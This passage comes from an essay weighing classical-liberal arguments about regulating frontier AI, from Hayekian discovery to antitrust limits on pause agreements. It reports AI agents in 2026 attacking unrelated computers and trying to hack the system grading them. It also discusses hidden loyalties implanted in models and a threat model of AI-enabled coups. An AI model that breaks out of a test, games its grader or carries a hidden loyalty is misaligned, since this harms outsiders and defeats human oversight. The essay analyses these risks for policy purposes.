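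Broughel still allows for strict limits where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, he thinks it would be reasonable to legally restrict access to software that would probably give people easy access to methods for making dangerous pathogens. When he wrote, he saw little concrete evidence of extreme danger from AI. His first step is easier to satisfy now, at least for computer attacks, since Anthropic has withheld a model because of its hacking skill and companies' own experiments have led to attacks on outsiders.

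Thierer's principle of permissionless innovation turns Hayek's idea of discovery into a practical rule for legislators. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he objected to letting fear of hypothetical worst cases guide policy "at every turn", because this prevents experiments from which everyone would learn. His history of American telecommunications provides the evidence. According to *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, a submission by the International Center for Law & Economics to the White House science office, detailed mandates in the 1980s and 1990s delayed digital networks and mobile phones. Those delays did harm, but nobody suggests that unregulated mobile phones might have caused a catastrophe, as some fear frontier AI could.

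### Locking in a bad arrangement

Ball's worry is less that the first AI rules will be wrong, which he takes for granted, than that they will be permanent. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, in 2025, meaning that early choices narrow the later ones. (He has since joined OpenAI, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) announced, so he now works for a company that such rules would bind.)

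One of Ball's examples is open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. He took up AI policy partly to defend it, because widely available models might stop a few companies from becoming far more powerful than everyone else. A safety rule that ended open-source AI could help produce the imbalance of power that the people who wrote it feared. Ball admits he may have this backwards, and that open-source AI may turn out to be terrible. He thinks nobody knows enough yet to decide.

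He also asks how future systems will learn. Developers might give a model a much larger working memory, which would change little for regulators. Or they might build a model that permanently updates itself as it works, so the system customers use in June would differ from the one the company tested in January. A rule written for one kind of system would work poorly for the other.

Ball therefore wants government to act late unless a threat is well defined. His example of a well-defined threat is quantum computers. Mathematicians have very good reason to think they could break the codes that protect today's communications, so it made sense to design new codes years ahead. For AI, he says that 60 or 70% confidence in a forecast may justify a personal investment but not a law that binds millions of people.

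His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that a government that waits for clarity may miss its chance, because writing rules and training staff takes years, and AI may never stop changing long enough for a perfect moment to arrive. Early rules would also let officials practise. Ball himself has not waited for certainty. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, but a year later he supported its narrower successor, SB 53. He changed position partly because OpenAI had meanwhile released a model that reasoned through problems step by step, which convinced him that serious capabilities were close.

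### Costs that no price carries

The tin market works because whoever uses tin pays for it. The danger that a frontier developer's experiments pose to outsiders is an externality, so the price of its services doesn't include that danger. Buyers therefore use more of those services than they otherwise would, just as they would buy more tin if strangers paid half its cost.

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that prices cannot regulate harms such as factory smoke and deforestation, because the damage reaches people other than the property's owner, and that society must then find some substitute. So a Hayekian can't defeat a rule meant to protect outsiders just by pointing to the advantages of prices.

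Customer pressure only partly fills the gap. Depp is right that a company known for unsafe products will lose business, but the victims of the 2026 cyberattacks had not bought the systems that attacked them, so they could not take their business elsewhere.

The best rejoinder is that officials don't know the right price just because the market lacks one. Any charge they set would depend on the same kind of disputed probability as apocalypse insurance. This is a strong objection to a finely calculated tax, but a much weaker one to a simple precaution, such as cutting an experimental system off from the internet, which is worth taking across a wide range of estimates of that probability.

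### Errors nobody can correct

Discovery through competition depends on people surviving their mistakes. The disappointed seller in Hayek's account survives to try something else, and rivals learn from the failure. If one company's mistake killed everybody, no rival would be left to learn from it. Even a smaller disaster, such as an epidemic that killed millions before anyone could change course, could do more harm than the lesson would justify.

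The International Center for Law & Economics defends waiting to regulate by appealing to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until you know more. But suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous and would do $200 billion of damage in the year before anyone found out. A rule against it would prevent the damage but cost $10 billion a year in lost benefits. Waiting a year would cost $20 billion on average, so the rule is the better choice.

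The answer changes if legislators don't repeal the rule and it lasts twenty years. There is a 90% chance that the danger was imaginary, in which case the country would pay $10 billion a year for nineteen more years. This adds $171 billion to the average cost and makes waiting far cheaper. But if the rule expires after a year unless legislators renew it, the average cost falls back to $10 billion, and acting is better again.

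These figures are invented, but they show that Ball's fear supports expiry dates more than inaction. Both Broughel and the center recommend expiry dates for AI rules. Expiry dates can also fail if the companies that benefit from a rule lobby to renew it. And the calculation holds only if the country can absorb the $200 billion. If the damage were permanent, waiting would remove the choice it was supposed to keep open.

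The center cites commercial spaceflight as a case where waiting worked. A 2004 law stopped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from setting safety rules for passenger spacecraft until 2023, unless a serious accident happened first. Companies had to inform passengers of the dangers in writing and get their consent. Reusable rockets and private space stations followed, and regulators gained two decades of evidence.

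The comparison supports limits on AI companies as much as it supports freedom. The government delayed regulating only the safety of passengers, who had agreed to the risk, and still licensed every launch to protect people on the ground. A similar AI policy would leave willing customers largely free but keep some advance control over tests that could hurt other people.

Opponents of early limits reply that most mistakes in AI are not fatal and that warnings will come before any disaster. Broughel thought there would presumably be early signs. The incidents of 2026 fit his expectation, since the damage was repairable and other companies could learn from it. The incidents are also a reason to act on such signs, and people outside the companies can do so only if they hear about them.

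### The developers are still learning too

Hayek's argument against planners is that the person on the spot should decide because they know something the distant official doesn't. With frontier AI, the person on the spot is often guessing as well. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024), Howell notes that even insiders are still learning what their systems can do.

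This weakens the case for leaving every decision to the developers, but it doesn't make officials experts. Developers still know far more than anyone else about how they trained a model and what happened in its latest tests. According to Dickinson, agencies struggle to hire specialists, and even good specialists in government don't see how companies use the technology from day to day. If officials ask the companies for this knowledge, they may end up with rules that suit the companies.

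Officials know some things that developers don't. Governments hold secrets about weapons and hostile hackers, and the International Center for Law & Economics observed that the tests in the June order rely partly on classified benchmarks. So the relevant knowledge is divided between the two sides. Hayek wrote that local knowledge is useful only if the decision is left to the person who has it or made "with his active coöperation". Joint testing fits the second condition quite well, provided that the company is really cooperating and not simply obeying.

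Regulators can also design rules to bring out information. The economist Roland Fryer, in a March 2026 Wall Street Journal column quoted on aritang's personal website, accepts that regulators will always lack some information, and says the question is whether they "build systems that reveal information or bury it deeper". A company will be tempted to test less if admitting a failed test would ruin it, but it has a reason to look harder for problems if reporting the failure gives it some protection. Officials don't need to know the danger beforehand to write a rule that protects companies for reporting.

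### Goals instead of methods

Regulators can set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it, or they can dictate the method. Broughel gives the example of a self-driving car that must recognise pedestrians. A goal-based rule would require a certain accuracy, while a method-based rule would require lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Regulators need to know much less to set the goal, and engineers remain free to find something better than lidar.

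Method-based rules become outdated quickly. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that an American standard requires a car's brakes to have a foot control, which makes little sense in a car without a driver. General Motors asked for an exemption in January 2018. The regulator spent fifteen months on the request before asking for public comment, and the company gave up in 2020. Rules that apply only to models above a set amount of computing power, a common proposal, have the same weakness, and Ball expects them to become outdated too.

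Some goals for frontier AI are hard to measure. Engineers can drive a car past thousands of pedestrians and count the failures, but nobody can run thousands of trials to see how often a model helps cause a catastrophe. A model that passes every test may also do something no tester thought of. If Ball's complaint for the Foundation for American Innovation was right, the government spent June 2026 enforcing a goal it had not managed to define.

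More modest goals are easier to define. One example is a rule that a developer's experimental system must not enter computers the developer has no permission to use. Outsiders can check after the fact whether a developer followed this rule, and the companies behind the attacks of 2026 did not. The rule requires no theory of how AI might end the world, and it lets each developer choose how to isolate its tests. But it might not stop a catastrophe in time, because the first serious breach could cause one. People who want more protection have to accept some rules about method, such as a requirement to test in isolation, and keep those rules up to date.

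Regulators can compromise between setting goals and prescribing methods. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI submit a plan for updating a product and checking each update. Once it approves the plan, the company does not need permission for each planned update. A regulator could similarly approve a frontier developer's system for catching dangerous behaviour instead of approving each model. It would still need officials who can tell whether the system is good or only well documented.

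### Unknown risks and unknown remedies

In a 1921 book, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer faces risk because it knows from long records roughly how many houses will burn down next year, though not which ones. A person who starts a new kind of business faces uncertainty because they have no such records and have to rely on judgement.

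Howell thinks that governments have treated AI's uncertainty as if it were risk. She counted 767 uses of the word "risk" in the final text of the European Union's AI Act and 101 in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order never mentioned uncertainty, and the Act used the word only about the law itself. Both call for companies to list the dangers of their AI and write plans to manage them. This assumes that companies know what the dangers are, but a company could complete all the paperwork and still miss an important one.

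Testers can measure how often an AI model breaks into a practice network, but the danger of extinction remains uncertain in Knight's sense. Classical liberals usually admire people who act under uncertainty, and Knight explained profit as the reward for doing so. That admiration makes most sense when people stake their own money. It is harder to extend to a developer whose misjudgement would kill other people.

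The strongest argument for regulatory restraint is that if nobody knows how AI might go wrong, nobody knows whether a given limit would help. Broughel gives the example of a pause, which might stop careful companies while hostile governments and criminals carried on. That would leave the most dangerous systems in the worst hands. He concludes that prevention is never automatically better than resilience, his term for letting people grow richer and more capable so that they can cope with whatever happens.

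A limit doesn't necessarily help just because the danger is large, but some remedies depend much less than others on a correct theory of the danger. Mediterranean ports made ships wait offshore for weeks during outbreaks of plague, centuries before anyone knew what caused it. Keeping sick people away from healthy ones was sensible on almost any theory of the disease. People also burned perfumes to purify the air, which was based on a false theory and did nothing. For AI, isolating dangerous tests and protecting models from thieves are like quarantine, because they help whether the main threat is a criminal, a foreign spy or the system itself. A law requiring one particular technique for making AI obedient would be more like burning perfume, because it would be useless if the technique didn't work.

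LawAI, the legal research institute behind *Radical Optionality*, takes a similar approach. It wants governments to quickly adopt the policies that add safety with little harm to innovation, and to keep their ability to make larger decisions later. Ball also supports small steps now, so much of the remaining dispute is over which policies count as small steps.

Ignorance is also an argument against some deregulation, because legislators who know too little to write a good AI rule may also know too little to forbid everyone else from trying one. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI, with no federal policy to replace their laws. In a blog post opposing it, LawAI compared trying to settle in advance who should govern a new technology to choosing an office's furniture before anyone has drawn the blueprints.

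Hayek's idea of discovery might then apply to regulators too. States could try different rules and copy the ones that worked, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that varied local policies allow experiment and adjustment over time. But experiments work only if bad ideas can fail. Gus Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne, quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics, point out that if Amazon's Prime service had been a bad idea, customers would have ignored it and competitors would have gained. A bad government rule stays in force whether or not anyone likes it. Some reformers hope to introduce competition by having private inspectors vie for developers' business.

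Frontier AI is also poorly suited to state experiments. Economists who favour local rules do so only when the local government bears the full effects of its policy, but a model trained in California can harm people in Ohio or Australia. Developers also cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state tends to set the rule for all of them, leaving no other rule to compare it with.

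### Could AI do the planner's job?

Dickinson holds that no central decision-maker could gather the knowledge it needs, "however expert and however advanced its AI". Others have long hoped that better machines would solve this problem. In the 1960s, the socialist economist Oskar Lange argued that a computer could do the market's calculations faster than the market. Hayek granted that an economy could produce more if somebody could enter everyone's knowledge into a central computer, but he thought it unfair to judge markets against that ideal because nobody knew how to reach it.

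AI gives the hope new support, because a system that reads messages, listens to meetings and watches production lines can pick up knowledge that nobody would have put into a statistical return. As more people do their jobs through AI assistants, more of what they know gets recorded. But Dickinson's house insurance is still a problem for the planner, because no machine can collect a preference that its owner hasn't yet formed. People would also have reason to mislead a planner who decided what they got. If everyone else has AI too, they can make faster and more complicated plans, so the planner has more to predict.

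Whether AI could run an economy doesn't settle whether to limit AI labs, because stopping a company from endangering its neighbours takes far less knowledge. AI might make this narrower task easier for regulators, for instance by reading a lab's test records faster than any team of inspectors. Hayek defended individual freedom partly by arguing that nobody could know enough to direct everyone else. A different worry is that an AI able to gather a whole society's scattered knowledge would remove that obstacle for whoever controlled it, which at present would more probably be a company than a government.

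## Could AI companies themselves become a threat to liberty?

Classical liberals are usually most suspicious of the state, because only the state may lawfully tax, conscript and imprison people. A company can only offer a deal, and anyone who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. This is roughly why Cowen trusts private companies with powerful AI more than any government. But this reasoning holds only if companies have competitors and can't force people to obey, and advanced AI might change both conditions.

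### Ambition and monopoly

James Madison, one of the main architects of the US Constitution, argued in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that written limits on power don't enforce themselves. He wanted each branch of government to have the means and the motive to resist the others, so that one official's ambition would check another's. He also thought a republic had to protect one part of society from injustice by another part. He expected this protection to come mostly from the many competing interests in a large country, which would make it hard for any one of them to dominate the rest.

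In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose checks and balances among citizens, the state, companies and the most capable AI systems. They count those systems as a fourth power in society because AI already screens job applicants and decides on loans with little human involvement. Although they don't claim that AI systems are persons, a classical liberal has reason to resist treating them as a separate power, since a company could then blame its software for its own decisions.

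Hayek worried less than Madison about private power. In *The Road to Serfdom* he preferred private monopolies to state ones, because a private monopoly is rarely complete or lasting, while a government can protect its own monopoly from rivals. But in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he argued that a private monopoly can sometimes be coercive. If people settle in an oasis where water is plentiful and then every spring but one dries up, the owner of the last spring can make the others do whatever he wants. Hayek contrasted this with a famous painter who charges an enormous fee, which coerces nobody because people can live without the portrait.

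In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek argues that a famous painter who charges a very high fee coerces no one, but that the owner of the only spring in an oasis can. Today's AI companies are more like the painter. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok compete for the same subscribers, and someone who dislikes one can switch to another in minutes. A company would be more like the spring's owner if hospitals, banks and power stations could not run without its model.

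Hayek's remedy for a monopolist who owns the only water in an oasis was to make him treat all customers alike, much as the rule of law makes a government treat all citizens alike. This rule spares officials from having to work out the right price. But it would not constrain a company that stops selling its best AI system and keeps it for its own use.

### Freedom from a kindly master

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) applies Pettit's account of freedom to AI. Pettit imagines a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave still takes care to please his master, who could change his mind at any time. Pettit says one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. Some interference is welcome, since an alcoholic may be grateful to a friend who locks up the drink. People are free when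 they have what Pettit calls "antipower", a way to hold the stronger party to account.

Hamilton's examples come from advertising and social media. In one, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements on a shared device don't spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour even though no advertiser has interfered with him. Hamilton also argues that technology companies can influence elections, and that governments struggle to hold them accountable because the companies operate across borders and change their products quickly.

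The engagement ring example is weak evidence of domination, because the shopper can escape with a couple of clicks. A firm that has built its whole product on one frontier model is more exposed. The developer could raise the price, change the model or withdraw it, so the firm may think twice before criticising the developer in public. Its protections are a contract that requires notice and the option of moving to a rival developer. Here Pettit's theory mostly supports the enforceable contracts and competition that classical liberals already want. But people who live with the consequences of a developer's experiments have no contract with it and can't escape those consequences by switching to a rival.

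Philosophers who define freedom as the absence of interference, among them Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that power nobody is likely to use takes away little freedom. On their view, a company with overwhelming technology and a good record is no great threat to liberty. Pettit's view implies that such a company would threaten liberty whatever its record, because everyone would depend on its continued goodwill.

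Automation doesn't always increase domination. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, argue that a program has no will of its own and could replace the discretion of moody or biased officials. They add that citizens must be able to challenge its decisions, or it may carry out its makers' wishes.

### Rulers who no longer need followers

Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to process paperwork, and workers to turn up. Any of them can refuse, which gives ordinary people some power under the worst governments. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

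One estimate of how large an AI workforce might be starts with the computing power the largest AI company might have by 2030, equal to 100 million of the high-end chips in use when the estimate was made. Each chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and the company would use its chips about 40% of the time, which gives 8 × 10²² calculations a second, or roughly 10²³. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³). The estimate is extremely rough, since its range runs from the staff of a very large company to more than the world's population.

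A leader could use such a workforce to seize power. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The chief executive of an AI company might order its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations, including those that armies buy. Or a few executives might keep the best hacking and planning systems to themselves and use them to take control of other people's military robots. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. After a coup, a strike would achieve little because AI would do the work, and the new ruler could replace the people who had helped.

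Davidson and colleagues stressed in April 2025 that their argument depended on AI far more capable than any that then existed. That gap has since narrowed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also describes the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

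| Step towards an AI-enabled coup | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does much of the work of building better AI | Under way at leading companies |
| AI agents attack computers without instructions to do so | Happened in summer 2026, with little economic damage |
| Somebody hides a loyalty inside a model | Researchers have demonstrated the principle with "sleeper agents" |
| One company gains an overwhelming lead | Not seen |
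| Robots replace most soldiers | Not seen |
| AI replaces so many workers and officials that a strike has no effect | Not seen |

The steps that would let one person rule without followers are still missing. The argument also depends on someone at the top wanting power, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many such people there are. They note that a person who at first wants only a little more influence could end up attempting a coup.

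Grossman (2026) argues in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that apocalyptic fears distract people from damage AI is already doing, often because its users trust it too much. He cites Israeli officers who testified that they felt morally absolved of killing civilians when AI had chosen the target. This testimony also bears on coups, because it suggests that AI can weaken soldiers' consciences as a check on power long before robots replace them.

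Several of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose fit Madison's case for dividing and checking power. Armies would buy AI from more than one supplier, no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup, and independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties. Developers would also share their best systems with several outside groups. Governments could write many of these conditions into their purchase contracts, which companies are free to turn down. Davidson and colleagues also want legislation. A classical liberal would want a reason to go beyond contracts, and the reason is that a purchase contract can't bind a company that doesn't sell to the government.

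### A corridor between two dangers

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier (2025) discuss both private and state power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They draw on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and keep pace with each other. If the state gets too far ahead, it becomes despotic. If it is too weak, people live at the mercy of feuds, local strongmen and oppressive customs.

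Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that AGI could make the state too strong or too weak to sustain a free society. Officials could use it to watch everyone and enforce every rule automatically, or private groups could become so capable that the state loses its authority and can no longer govern them. Bullock and his coauthors recommend technical safeguards, human oversight within agencies, and rules that can adapt.

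The second danger is a state too weak to enforce the law against a powerful company, so a weaker state doesn't always mean more liberty. Property rights and contracts depend on courts whose orders people obey. If a company could ignore a judgment because the police and the tax office relied on its systems, other people couldn't enforce their rights against it. A classical liberal therefore has reason to want a state that is limited in its purposes but strong enough to enforce the law against an AI developer. The theory doesn't show how wide the corridor is or where a country stands in it, so both opponents and supporters of regulation can appeal to it.

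### If a market builds a government

*AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Compact, starts from the usual defence of free markets, that competition makes everyone richer and state interference leads towards tyranny. But some leaders of the AI industry predict that their technology will create a permanent underclass. Many in the industry have also absorbed an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that one AI project might get so far ahead that it could dominate the world. Bostrom called the result a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the global level. If the industry is building that, the essay argues, leaving it alone means accepting the kind of top-down project that classical liberalism exists to oppose.

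The essay quotes Ball, who called the state a "tragic necessity" and wondered whether AI might one day take over enough of its core functions to make new forms of civilisation possible. Ball said the idea intrigued the classical liberal in him and frightened the conservative. A reader of the essay joked that if rule by computer turned out badly, consumers would stop buying the computer.

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes how a market might produce a government. People without a state hire private agencies to protect them, and one agency comes to dominate each region. That agency then stops outsiders from using unreliable methods to enforce their own rights and compensates them by protecting them too, which makes it a state that nobody planned. Nozick thought such a state legitimate if no step in its formation violated anyone's rights and if it did nothing beyond protecting people.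 By that standard, a defender of markets doesn't have to accept everything a market produces. A company that took control through superior AI would rule people who had never hired it, and nothing would confine it to protecting them.

Ball replied that he does not think a singleton is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted. He said that much of that change was imposed on people and that it was for the better in the end, but that a reasonable person at the time could have opposed it. Ball asked what a classical liberal of the period should have thought, and left the question open.

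The comparison is reassuring only if AI spreads as steam power did. Thousands of competing owners built mills and railways, and their machines needed workers, who could strike and eventually won the vote. If one developer keeps extending its lead by using its AI to improve its AI, ownership may not spread so widely. Several companies were still close together at the frontier in 2026, which supports Ball's view for now.

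### Spreading the technology

One liberal answer to concentrated power is to put the technology in as many hands as possible. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, made the case in 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), he compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can design so that it is impossible to misuse. Rules that demand a safe model therefore push companies to keep the full version to themselves and sell the public a narrow service. Employees with full access gain an enormous advantage. Ambitious people then try to steal the model, or to get jobs at the few companies or government offices that control it. (Howard also objected that licences would shut out new competitors.)

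Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. They could secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories and require disclosure when someone connects an AI system to one. He thought most people would use powerful open models to create and protect, so defenders would outnumber attackers.

In his essay, he wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model only calculates until somebody uses it. The cyberattacks of 2026, which came out of developers' own tests, are evidence against that claim. But he was right that the most powerful systems might stay within a small circle, as Mythos did when Anthropic held it back from general release.

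In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a more selective version of accelerationism called "d/acc", for defensive accelerationism. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, indoor air filters, and software that can be mathematically proven secure. He also sees a political benefit, because small communities can stay free without a powerful protector where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland.

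Buterin doesn't oppose all limits. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he favoured legal liability, especially for users, since they decide what an AI system does, and also considered liability for the companies that deploy and develop it. If that proved too weak, he would accept a "soft pause" that cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would contain a part that needed new signatures every week from several international bodies. The signatures would keep either all the chips running or none, so the signatories could not punish a particular company.

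That last feature should appeal to classical liberals, because it makes the pause a general rule and removes case-by-case discretion. The measure is still drastic, because governments would have to force every major chip manufacturer to install the part, and the signatories could halt a large share of the world's computing, including work that endangers nobody.

Stout (2026) argues in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that the danger lies in particular AI abilities and in who can use them. He suggests that developers might check customers' identities, as banks do, before giving access to the most sensitive functions. He also argues that the abilities that create the risk are needed to manage it, so defensive AI has to spread to firms, towns and individuals rather than stay under central control.

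Mythos partly supports him, since it helped companies repair their software. But they benefited because Anthropic gave them a head start. If it had released the model for anyone to download, attackers would have started at the same time. The head start also required a private company to decide which firms deserved early protection, which is the kind of discretion that worries Pettit and Howard.

### When attack is easier than defence

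Spreading a technology makes people safer only if it helps defenders at least as much as attackers. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) questions whether this will always be true. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far humanity has drawn mostly beneficial balls and some that do both good and harm. It has not drawn a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it, but Bostrom sees no reason to think the urn contains none.

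His main example is an alternative history in which making a nuclear bomb takes no rare materials, only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists could not have known beforehand that making one would be difficult in our world. In the alternative history, cities would not survive for long, because there is always somebody willing to destroy one. If one person in a million were willing, that would be about 8,000 people today. The other 8 billion, however good their intentions, could not protect a city from a nuclear explosion by owning bombs too.

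Dangers from AI vary in how closely they resemble this example. In computing, defenders can often repair a weakness once they know about it, so wide access may favour them in the long run, even if many are slow to install the repair. Biological attacks are harder to defend against because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute, while a virus spreads by itself. Buterin's air filters are meant to help defenders, but people would have to install them before an attack.

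Bostrom's possible remedies should alarm any liberal. He thought civilisation might survive a "black ball", a technology that destroys it by default, only with extremely effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance. He described a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones so that officials can watch for dangerous behaviour. He recognised that such a system could itself produce permanent tyranny, and he presented it as a possibility to think about, not as a policy to adopt now.

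A classical liberal could conclude that early limits on a few developers would protect liberty better than universal surveillance later, because inspecting a handful of companies intrudes on far fewer people than watching everyone who might download a dangerous model. Howard replies that officials could not stop at a handful, because volunteers can pool ordinary gaming computers to train a model, and catching them would require policing private homes. The strength of this objection depends on whether pooled home computers can produce a model as dangerous as those from the largest data centres. As long as they can't, officials can limit the most dangerous work without policing homes.

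### The labs ask to slow down

By mid-2026 some of the companies were asking for limits themselves. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI paused its own training for a time, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff from several companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, compared the coming burst of AI progress to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

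According to Fortune (2026), the staff wanted government-backed checks that would hold every company to the same rules, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. Game theorists call this problem a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each earn $10 billion if both were careful, but only $6 billion if both raced, because racing causes accidents. If only one races, it earns $14 billion and the careful one earns $3 billion. Each company earns more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each earns $6 billion instead of $10 billion.

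Two bakers who agree to bake less bread to raise its price face the same dilemma, since each can profit by secretly baking more. The public benefits when their agreement collapses, because bread gets cheaper. A pact on AI safety is different if it mostly benefits outsiders who would otherwise bear the danger. The companies' private incentives look alike in both cases, so a court or a voter has to judge what the pact is for.

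In September, Amodei proposed a three-part plan. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Anthropic promised to do so regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure because researchers could now study capable models directly, whereas a pause in 2023 would have left them with little to study.

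He added that coordination would buy this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A sceptic could quote this against him, because if everyone slows down together, the leading companies keep their lead. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They are not arguing as classical liberals, but Adam Smith was also suspicious of coordination among competitors.

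Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Rivals then became more interested in those practices, an effect he likened to Smith's invisible hand. The mechanism should appeal to classical liberals because it needs no officials, but the evidence for it is the account of a chief executive who benefits from the comparison. It also depends on companies having to compete for scarce human researchers. If AI comes to do the research, companies will have less reason to care what those researchers think, just as a ruler with robot soldiers would have less reason to care about the loyalty of human ones.

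### Free contract or cartel?

Classical liberals defend the freedom to make contracts, and an agreement among AI companies to slow development is a contract. Rothbard defended cartels on this ground. He thought businesses had a right to cooperate, and that a cartel that served customers badly would fall apart without the state's support. A strict libertarian of his kind would let AI companies sign any such agreement and object only if they asked the state to force others to join.

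In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith observed that people in the same trade seldom meet without their conversation ending in some plot against the public. He thought no law could prevent such meetings without violating liberty, but that the law should do nothing to encourage them. Late in life, Hayek proposed that courts refuse to enforce any agreement in restraint of trade, and that anyone a group tried to bully into complying be able to sue for damages. Under Hayek's rule, AI companies could legally promise one another to slow down, but none could sue another for breaking the promise.

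American law is stricter. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between businesses that restrain trade. For most agreements among competitors, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and an agreement to limit output is the classic example. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause could fall into that group, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

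Safety may not be a sufficient legal defence for AI companies that agree to limit competition. A national engineering society once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and, as in the externality argument, fall mostly on people outside any transaction. Even so, the companies would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

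Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little assurance that rivals will follow. A formal agreement with notification, verification and penalties would work much better, but these features would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. Felstead thinks it would be easier to defend a compromise in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

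On September 12, Amodei published his plan, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition, which would reduce the value of what customers pay for. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs also cite the July staff statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

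The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company that slows down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, claimed that AI could kill everyone if private agreements among powerful companies controlled its safety. So the suit combines a customer's complaint that progress will be too slow with something like Pettit's complaint about unaccountable power.

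The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement. Executives who publicly praise a rival's essay have not obviously promised one another anything, and Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators did not depend on its rivals. The plaintiffs' argument about power is stronger. If a few companies could jointly decide how fast a technology reaches everyone else, customers could no longer punish one company by switching to another, and patients hoping for a new medicine would have no say in the delay.

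Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that he asked the US government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting on safety. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy.

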